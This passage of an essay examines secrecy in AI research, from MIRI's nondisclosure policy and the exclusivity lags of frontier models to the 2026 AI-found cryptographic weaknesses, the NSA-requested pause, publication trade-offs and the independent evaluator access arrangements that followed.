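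Soares also thought secrecy would help the research. MIRI's staff had noticed they avoided whole areas of thought because an idea there might be dangerous to share. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. He added that writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few people outside MIRI.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, work with outsiders and raise money. He considered these drawbacks substantial but predicted that research would go faster overall.

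MIRI continued to hire staff and raise money while withholding research. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three new research staff, including a well-known programmer, Edward Kmett, and predicted a total of six to eight hires by the end of 2019. In 2020 MIRI received more than $6 million and decided it did not need a formal winter fundraiser. Most of the money came from a single large funder, Open Philanthropy, so secrecy might have been a bigger problem for an organisation that depends on many small donors.

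In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had tried to find a new basis for building AI that would be easier to understand and direct than today's methods. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left because their skills suited the abandoned work.

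From September 2022, a later MIRI team of a handful of young researchers worked on alignment with Soares as a part-time mentor. One of them, Thomas Kwa, described the secrecy in more detail in an online dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Kwa was frustrated by the process and "pretty underwhelmed" by the results. Soares had kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were close to ones that could make AI more capable. As Kwa understood the rules, the team needed Soares's approval to pass on what he did share. Since the purpose was to learn how Soares thought, they struggled to separate his ideas from their own and needed long conversations to work out what they could tell anyone. In practice, this discouraged them from sharing anything.

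They also missed out on criticism. When they talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at another AI safety organisation, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa had also heard former MIRI staff complain that they had to build parts of a project without knowing what the parts were for. Feynman's punched-card operators at Los Alamos also didn't know at first what their work was for.

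Other members of the team were less critical. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy rules reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. Peter Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress but thought he had learned things he could not easily have learned elsewhere. A commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* had heard that MIRI's confidentiality rules were "fairly paralyzing for some people". Soares replied there that the team had misunderstood the agreement, and that they were supposed to follow the judgement of their own leader, Vivek Hebbar, and did not owe secrecy to Soares. If so, part of the harm came from the rules not being explained clearly.

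In the same discussion, a team member put the chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build more capable AI at about 15%. If it would help, there was perhaps a 15% chance of it reaching the AI companies while the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked freely to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) with secrecy and 7.5% (0.15 × 0.5) without it. A reduction of about five percentage points might matter a lot if the harm would be catastrophic, but the team member stressed that every number was very rough. Kwa thought the team should have worked openly until it started to get impressive results, and only then gone private.

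Secrecy was probably not the main reason the team produced so little. Its members had little research experience and saw Soares for only one week in six. Gillen estimated that poor communication with Soares roughly halved the project's speed. Gillen did not object to the secrecy, though he agreed that the project had failed if judged by whether it solved any part of alignment. The problem was also extremely hard, and in 2020 MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most approaches other people had published. The clearest harm from the secrecy seems to be that the team took longer to learn that its plan was weak.

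Withholding also left outsiders unable to learn from MIRI's failures. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did not work. Other researchers may therefore spend years on the same dead ends.

### Has research slowed down?

In summer 2026 DeepMind seemed to be falling behind. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and planned to follow it with Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. In those four months, Kahn noted, Anthropic released two significant updates to its Claude Opus model and introduced a more powerful class of models called Mythos. Google missed its June target and another in mid-July, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

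The embargo is a poor explanation for these delays. Anthropic was also keeping its methods secret, and it was moving faster. In late 2025, a few months after the embargo became public, DeepMind's Gemini 3 model beat all its rivals, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response. By November 2026 Google had largely caught up again. Current and former staff told Kahn that the real problem was that the company was large, bureaucratic and risk-averse.

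Release dates are only a rough measure of research, since a company can hold back a finished model for testing or because it is too expensive to run. They also can't show how fast these companies would have moved if they had all published everything. AI companies have had more computing power every year and increasingly use their own models to do research, which could hide a real loss from secrecy. The record shows at most that withholding has not stopped rapid progress.

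One reason may be that the companies still read whatever their rivals publish. In 2026 a startup called Recursive Superintelligence described an AI system that proposed ways to improve AI training, tested them and kept the ones that worked. The system set records on three benchmarks, and on one of them it cut the processing time for AI calculations by 18%. Jack Clark of Anthropic promptly discussed the results in his newsletter.

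The companies also hire each other's researchers, which makes secrets harder to keep. By Zeki's figures, nearly four in ten of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic or OpenAI. They knew which approaches had worked and which had wasted months.

Universities and small companies depend much more on published papers, because they can rarely afford to hire people from the leading laboratories. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian startup that builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold may not be the best example, since the embargo was aimed at generative AI. But Iaria and colleagues found that scientists cut off from foreign research by the First World War suffered most from losing the very best papers, and about one in eight of the most-cited AI papers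 in 2022 came from DeepMind.

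## How long do unpublished AI advances stay exclusive?

Outsiders took 4 to 16 months to match three of OpenAI's best-known models after the company announced them. By 2026 the gap could be much shorter, at least in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic published the same long-sought result in the same month, and separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

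In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version. It published a paper on the design but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

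On 22 August, two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size before OpenAI released its own. They built it by following OpenAI's paper and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The delay had given OpenAI and its partners six months to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm.

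| OpenAI model | Announced | Comparable model that anyone could download | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Rivals took longest to match GPT-4, probably because it was so expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training it cost more than $100 million, which few rivals could afford at the time. OpenAI also kept the design secret.

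OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. It published test results but not the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to stop rivals from copying it. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar method the same day.

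These lags are counted from OpenAI's announcement of each model, so they leave out the time when nobody else knew about it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people think led to o1. If they are right, OpenAI was at least 14 months ahead of DeepSeek, and 10 of those months came before it announced o1. Rivals then learned that the approach worked, much as French scientists had learned from a British official's hint that they had the right idea for a hydrogen bomb.

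More recent estimates compare whole groups of models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models from any country, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In December 2026, a source quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind.

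All of these estimates measure performance, so they can't show how long a particular method stayed secret. A rival can reach the same score with a different method. The estimates also compare released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

### Rediscovery, copying, leaks and staff moves

A company can lose its lead without anyone rediscovering its method, for example if someone steals it. Better security can protect against theft, but it can't stop a rival from having the same idea.

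Some methods are visible in the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. This helps explain why o1's lead was so short. Users could not see the model's full reasoning, but they could see that it spent longer on hard questions and did better on them. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no sign that outsiders could detect.

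Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't reveal how the original developer produced those abilities. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Keeping a training method secret does little to prevent distillation, because a rival needs only access to the product.

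It is hard to tell how much of R1 DeepSeek developed itself and how much it copied from OpenAI. DeepSeek's paper described a fairly simple method that rewarded the model for correct answers, and other researchers soon reproduced parts of it on a small scale, so the method worked without o1's hidden reasoning. But DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model whose training data probably included some text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek most likely worked out the training method itself after seeing that OpenAI had succeeded, and may have gained some of R1's other abilities by copying.

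Leaks can end exclusivity much faster. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

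Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted thought human routes, such as recruiting an insider or getting an employee to talk, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees can also give away an idea by accident in a conference talk or at a party.

Nobody has measured how much a lab's lead shrinks when its staff move to competitors. A new employee may be able to steer colleagues away from a bad approach without revealing any specific secret, and no outsider would notice.

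A secret can also lose its value before anyone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. If a better method replaces a secret one after six months, keeping the old one secret for another five years brings little benefit. This is less true of a cryptographic weakness, which remains dangerous as long as people use the affected system.

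### What slows rivals?

A rival with very little computing power can still have good ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used to train two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power researchers used to develop each one. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of chip that AI companies used widely at the time. The corresponding threshold for total computation was about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in under a week for a few thousand dollars in rent.

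That result suggests hundreds of universities and small companies could rediscover many secret methods. But Barnett counted only successful ideas, so the figures leave out the resources spent on failures. The figures also come from methods outsiders already knew about, and the ones companies choose to hide might take more resources to develop.

Rivals also need to find out which ideas still work in a large model. Scher cites people in the industry who say that many promising ideas disappoint at greater scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important improvements from 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over those years, but their small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch from an older design, the LSTM,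 to the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get bigger.

Suppose that a new method's advantage over an old one grows with the fourth root of the computing power used:

advantage = (computing power ÷ computing power in a small test)^(1/4)

In the small test, the new method is only as efficient as the old one. With 10,000 times as much computing power, it is 10 times as efficient. A university group could invent the method, see no benefit and give up, while a large company that ran the bigger experiment would know it was valuable.

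Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are compatible, since developing an idea can cost little even when recognising its importance costs a lot. A company can therefore help its rivals a great deal just by revealing that a known idea works at scale, because they no longer need to spend money testing the alternatives. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing power slows frontier research.

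Rivals also need skilled people. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, although the estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. DeepSeek shows that a rival does not need to be as rich as OpenAI, but it was not a tiny operation. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

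These obstacles matter less for a weakness in an encryption method, because someone who stole a complete attack might need only enough computing power to run it.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for up to three variables, and at least one of those variables must have its specified value. The task is to decide whether any set of values meets all the conditions.

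Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. The hypothesis, which dates from around 2000, was that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed number δ greater than zero, no method can always solve the puzzle in fewer than about 2^(δ*n*) steps. Refuting it required a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. For example, if the exponent grew with the square root of *n*, quadrupling the number of variables would only double the exponent.

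OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those researchers already knew the answer, so their proofs show how quickly people can improve a published result but not how quickly they would have found it alone. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic's own refutation, dates the discovery of the main algorithm to 16 October. An internal Claude model found the algorithm without human input.

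If that date is right, Anthropic's model can't have copied the proof OpenAI published ten days later, and Anthropic had the result to itself for ten days at most. OpenAI could have made its own discovery any time before publishing it, so its private lead might have been longer.

The discoveries were probably independent, in that neither company used the other's proof. But a rumour that the hypothesis was false could have encouraged one of them to look for a disproof, and both companies' models had learned from much the same published mathematics. Human researchers had failed to refute the hypothesis for about 25 years. Two companies then did so at nearly the same time, which suggests they succeeded because their models had reached a similar level of ability. For discoveries of this kind, a company's lead may depend mainly on how soon a rival has an equally good model and uses it on the same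 problem.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Anthropic had published some of its earlier cryptography research in full. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that substantially weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model also improved on earlier attacks against a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Each result cost about $100,000 in computing.

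Neither attack threatened a system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the first one in June, gave the US government and other companies advance copies, and published both on 28 July. It released full papers and working code for the attack on HAWK, so outsiders could check the results. Its announcement ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

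This question may already have come up in practice. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had begun private talks about encryption in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

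The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed. Geo News reports that all three did, with Anthropic's work on hold from October and Google's from November. On 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Citing the *New York Times*, Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with the agency.

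These accounts of the pause rely mostly on anonymous sources, but several news organisations reported it separately. Altman also said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

On 2 December the NSA publicly warned that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, urged other organisations to upgrade as well. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

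The agencies tried to convey urgency without causing panic. Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* that officials did not yet see an "immediate and widespread threat". But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after attending a private briefing, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." When people asked which systems might be affected, he named RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect much of the internet.

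The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries. Two days later the companies confirmed this in the joint statement that Anthropic published, but they withheld the methods and exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't calculate either company's lead, although they can partly do so for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Rumours about the findings

Rumours had spread before the companies confirmed anything. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers that they had seen the findings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of their algorithms would break cryptography already in use. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*,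 the blogger Zvi (2026) writes that much of the early alarm seems to have come from people who mistook Aaronson's prediction for inside knowledge.

Some people claimed the companies had "cracked" encryption, which was more than the companies or the government had said. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply in price after the NSA's warning. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, brought forward their own upgrades. So the announcement did some good, even though the public had few facts and many of the rumours were wrong.

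The companies and the government also gave rivals useful information. By 6 December, anyone following the news knew that a weakness existed, that AI models had found it at least twice, and which types of cryptography Prince thought were at risk. They also knew that the companies thought more computing power might lead to further progress. The government could hardly have hidden that a weakness existed, because it had to give people a reason to replace systems that still appeared to work.

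### Should the companies have stopped looking?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that companies should delay publishing a dangerous result while defenders prepare, but objects to slowing discovery. It argues that cryptography became trustworthy because people kept trying to break it in public, and that a government can't assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, co-founded a company that sells encryption products and disclosed this in the article. The argument does not depend on that interest, and many cryptographers have made similar arguments since the NSA's dispute with academics in the late 1970s.

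The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is about two-thirds of the gap if Chinese models really are only 90 days behind, but the 90 days refer to general ability, which a company can keep improving while it pauses one kind of research. Its lead in cryptography might shrink during the pause but not disappear, and it could quickly make up some of the lost time with a better model.

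Supporters of a pause can reply that nobody can steal an attack that does not exist yet. Sabin and Olson write that any practical method of breaking encryption would immediately be a prime target for foreign spies, even if the company that found it behaved responsibly. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to hackers working for governments. Defenders also already know they need to replace the old cryptography, so a stronger attack would help them less than it would help a thief.

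The value of a pause depends on how likely an adversary is to find the attack alone. Suppose that this probability is *p* over the period when people are still using the old systems. If an American company completes the attack, there is also a probability *q* that the adversary steals it. If the two are independent, completing the attack raises the adversary's total chance of getting it by

*q*(1 − *p*)

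Suppose *q* is 30%. Completing the attack then adds only 3 percentage points to the danger if *p*, the adversary's chance of finding it anyway, is 90%, but 24 points if *p* is 20%. Goldwasser and Soghoian in effect argue that *p* is high, and two companies' separate discoveries are some evidence for that. But both companies are among the world's best at this work, so their success doesn't mean that a Chinese company or intelligence service is about to succeed.

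A pause is much harder to defend if it also stops companies from testing the new post-quantum standards. If those standards have a serious weakness, it would be far better to find it before the whole world adopts them. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the main ones. Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use, and welcomed the research as the kind of test that makes cryptography stronger. People could still move to something better if research on RSA stopped, but a halt to research on its replacements could give them a false sense of security.

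The US government may soon go beyond temporary requests. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work and let the agency see any significant findings first. Other rules would limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses. It was unclear whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. That would be a serious problem for American AI companies, which employ experts from around the world.

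### When AI agents join the search

The survival formula for a secret, exp(−*nrt*), gives a median lead of about 17 months for *n* = 10 outside groups that each have a chance rate *r* of 0.05 a year. If AI agents raise the number of capable searchers to 40, the median becomes

ln 2 ÷ (40 × 0.05) = 0.35 years

or about 4 months. The chance of the secret lasting six months falls from 78% to 37%. The chance of it lasting four years falls from 14% to about 1 in 3,000. The result would be the same if there were still ten groups but agents made each of them four times as fast, because only the product of *n* and *r* matters.

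Forty agents do not necessarily amount to 40 independent searches, though, because copies of the same model tend to try the same approaches. Running four times as many copies may help much less than adding three equally good but different models. Checking the results can also take longer than producing them. Anthropic's model took a week to find its attack on weakened AES, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A rival without good mathematicians might have the right answer and not know it. Checking is a smaller obstacle for attacks that someone can test by running them on a computer, as Anthropic could with HAWK.

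The formula also assumes that the search starts immediately. If a weakness is too difficult for any model that outsiders can use, they may make almost no progress until a better one appears, and then many of them could start at once. Suppose such a model becomes available after *T* months and 40 searchers then begin. The median lead is *T* plus about 4 months:

| Time until outsiders have an equally capable model | Median lead | Chance of lasting 7 months | Chance of lasting 4 years |
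|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 31% | Less than 0.1% |
| 3 months | 7 months | 51% | Less than 0.1% |
| 7 months | 11 months | 100% | Less than 0.2% |

Three months is close to the shortest estimate of China's lag, and seven months is Epoch AI's average. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their own systems by the middle of 2027, about seven months after their statement. On these assumptions, they have a reasonable chance of finishing before anyone else finds the weaknesses. Whichever lag is right, there is almost no chance that the secret will last until the start of 2031, when the wider change is due.

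The assumed search rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If *r* were 0.005, the median lead with 40 searchers would be about 3.5 years, even if they started immediately. The two companies' separate discoveries make such a low rate seem unlikely for groups with models as good as theirs. Other groups may also be slower because they can't afford the computing power, or because the companies' safeguards stop them from using the best models for this purpose.

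## How could hazardous AI findings be restricted at a tolerable cost?

Restrictions do the least harm to researchers and progress when they cover a few specific findings, such as an attack on encryption that people are already replacing, and last for a limited time. Restricting general methods for building better AI would affect many more researchers, and it would be harder to enforce because rivals can often work out the methods on their own.

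### Who gains more from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to decide whether publishing a finding would help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most are those who can apply a result but couldn't discover it themselves.

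Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the danger, if a good fix exists, and if the fix can reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can repair it for all its users at once, but locks can't be repaired that way. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a result should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it to justify publishing.

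A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let *p* be the chance that attackers get the finding without publication. Let *w* be the share of vulnerable systems that people protect after a private or general warning, and *d* the share they protect after full publication. If 100 points means that every capable attacker has the finding and every system is still vulnerable, the expected harm is

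withheld: 100 × *p*(1 − *w*)

published: 100 × (1 − *d*)

The numbers below are invented, and the harms are comparable only within a row.

| Finding | *p* | *w* | *d* | Harm if withheld | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw its maker doesn't know about | 30% | 0% | 95% | 30 | 5 |
| Weakness in widely used encryption | 30% | 40% | 50% | 18 | 50 |
| Cheaper way to train AI models | 70% | 0% | 5% | 70 | 95 |

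Publishing the browser flaw does more good than staying silent, because the maker can write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Telling the maker privately is better still. Once the maker has repaired 95% of browsers, publishing the details raises expected harm only from 1.5 to 5 points and lets other programmers learn from the mistake.

A weakness in encryption is a better candidate for withholding. People need to know that they should switch to another method, but not how the attack works, so publishing the full details protects few additional systems. Switching also takes years, and it cannot protect messages that a spy recorded beforehand.

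The training method is the hardest case. Nobody can send out a patch against more capable AI, so publication does little for defenders. But rivals will probably find the method soon, and it could make useful products cheaper. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrated on deliberate misuse and left such benefits out of their test, along with wider dangers such as military instability. Their test is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish a method whose main danger is that it speeds up AI development.

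They did conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software, and that AI researchers had borrowed too many arguments from software. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because software researchers often wait only about one month. But software researchers wait so that a flaw can be patched, and no patch would have stopped people from generating fake news with GPT-2.

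### The Corson report and NSDD-189

American officials in the early 1980s worried that the Soviet Union was learning military technology from American universities. In August 1982, after the Defense Department objected, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but very little of it through open science. The panel thought the United States would gain more security from staying ahead than from secrecy, and recommended leaving almost all university research unrestricted.

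The Corson panel accepted limited controls in a few grey areas, such as having researchers send a manuscript to their funding agency when they submitted it to a journal. It recommended these controls only where a field was moving quickly from basic science to application, the work had direct military uses, the Soviet Union would soon gain a significant advantage, and no other country was likely to give the information away. A practical attack on RSA encryption would probably meet all these conditions. A cheaper training method usually would not, since Chinese companies are only months behind and often publish their own methods.

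In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set a rule for federally funded research of the kind that scientists normally publish. If such research needs to be controlled for national security, the government should classify it. Otherwise, the government should not restrict publication unless a law requires it to.

Under NSDD-189, university researchers know before they start whether they will be free to publish. But officials have few options when an unclassified project produces alarming results, as the bird flu experiments did in 2011. The directive does not cover proprietary research, so it neither stops an AI company from withholding results nor sets out which results the company should withhold.

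### Delays with an end date

Researchers can also agree to publish on a fixed date. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The maker cannot ignore the warning forever, and the researchers know when they will get credit.

A delay with no fixed end date can last for years, as it did for the fission papers. A better default would be to publish automatically on a set date unless a reviewer outside the company approves an extension.

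A single publication date for the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 is hard to choose because Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be protected years before most other people. The companies could instead commit to publishing when most internet traffic uses the new standards, or when another group releases the same attack. After that, withholding the findings would mostly deprive defenders of information that attackers already had.

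### Review before publication

An independent reviewer can look for hazards that authors have missed or would prefer to ignore. AI researchers have tried only mild versions of such review. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to describe how their work might do harm. The next year the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, recommended that researchers consider possible harms early in a project and that conferences take them into account. Neither measure could prevent authors from posting a rejected paper online.

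Scher describes a compulsory version, in which organisations doing sensitive AI research would have to submit their results to inspectors. AI classifiers could screen the papers first to save time.

Suppose that researchers write 50,000 AI papers a year and 50 of them are hazardous. A classifier that catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 45 hazardous papers and 999 harmless ones. If each flagged paper takes a human reviewer one day, five reviewers could check them all within the year. Five reviewers would cost little, but about 22 harmless papers would be delayed for every hazardous one caught, and five hazardous papers would get through.

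Review at this stage may also come too late, as it did for bird flu. Scher therefore considers having researchers register their plans in advance, but warns that a project's results are hard to predict. The most hazardous AI findings may never reach a journal anyway, because the companies that make them do not plan to publish.

### Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Secret laboratories had their own journals and cleared reviewers, but most of those reviewers worked for the same government. AI companies could get more independent criticism by letting outsiders read their unpublished work. The main difficulty is agreeing on what the outsiders may disclose.

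In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and preventing anyone from evaluating two companies at once.

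The second idea would reduce leaks but make evaluation worse. Happer argued that Los Alamos and Livermore benefited from reviewing each other's designs. An evaluator who has seen only one AI company cannot tell whether its precautions are weaker than a competitor's, or whether both have secretly found the same thing.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have moved on from that position in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it normally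 removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had cut a lot.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

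Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms agreed earlier, which let Anthropic block the review entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. However, they had seen only an internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

More access came with more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

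METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is better than having no outside reviewer, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, much as they had to trust Whitehouse's statement that the cryptographic discovery was valid.

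### Sealed claims to priority

Scientists have long looked for ways to claim a discovery without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence meaning "as the extension, so the force", the law of springs now named after him.

A cryptographic hash does this job much better than an anagram. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. Researchers can use it as follows:

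1. They write up the finding, with their names and the date, and add a long random number. Without the random number, a rival who guessed the finding could hash likely descriptions of it and look for a match.
2. They run the file through a function such as SHA3-256, which produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash.
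3. They publish the hash somewhere that records a reliable date, and keep the file secret.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, they release the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the two hashes match.

A cheat might try to prepare two files that make different claims but have the same hash, then choose between them later. Among *k* files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so the cheat would need about 2¹²⁸ files to have a good chance of finding a match. A trillion computers, each computing a trillion hashes a second, would take roughly 10 million years to hash that many files.

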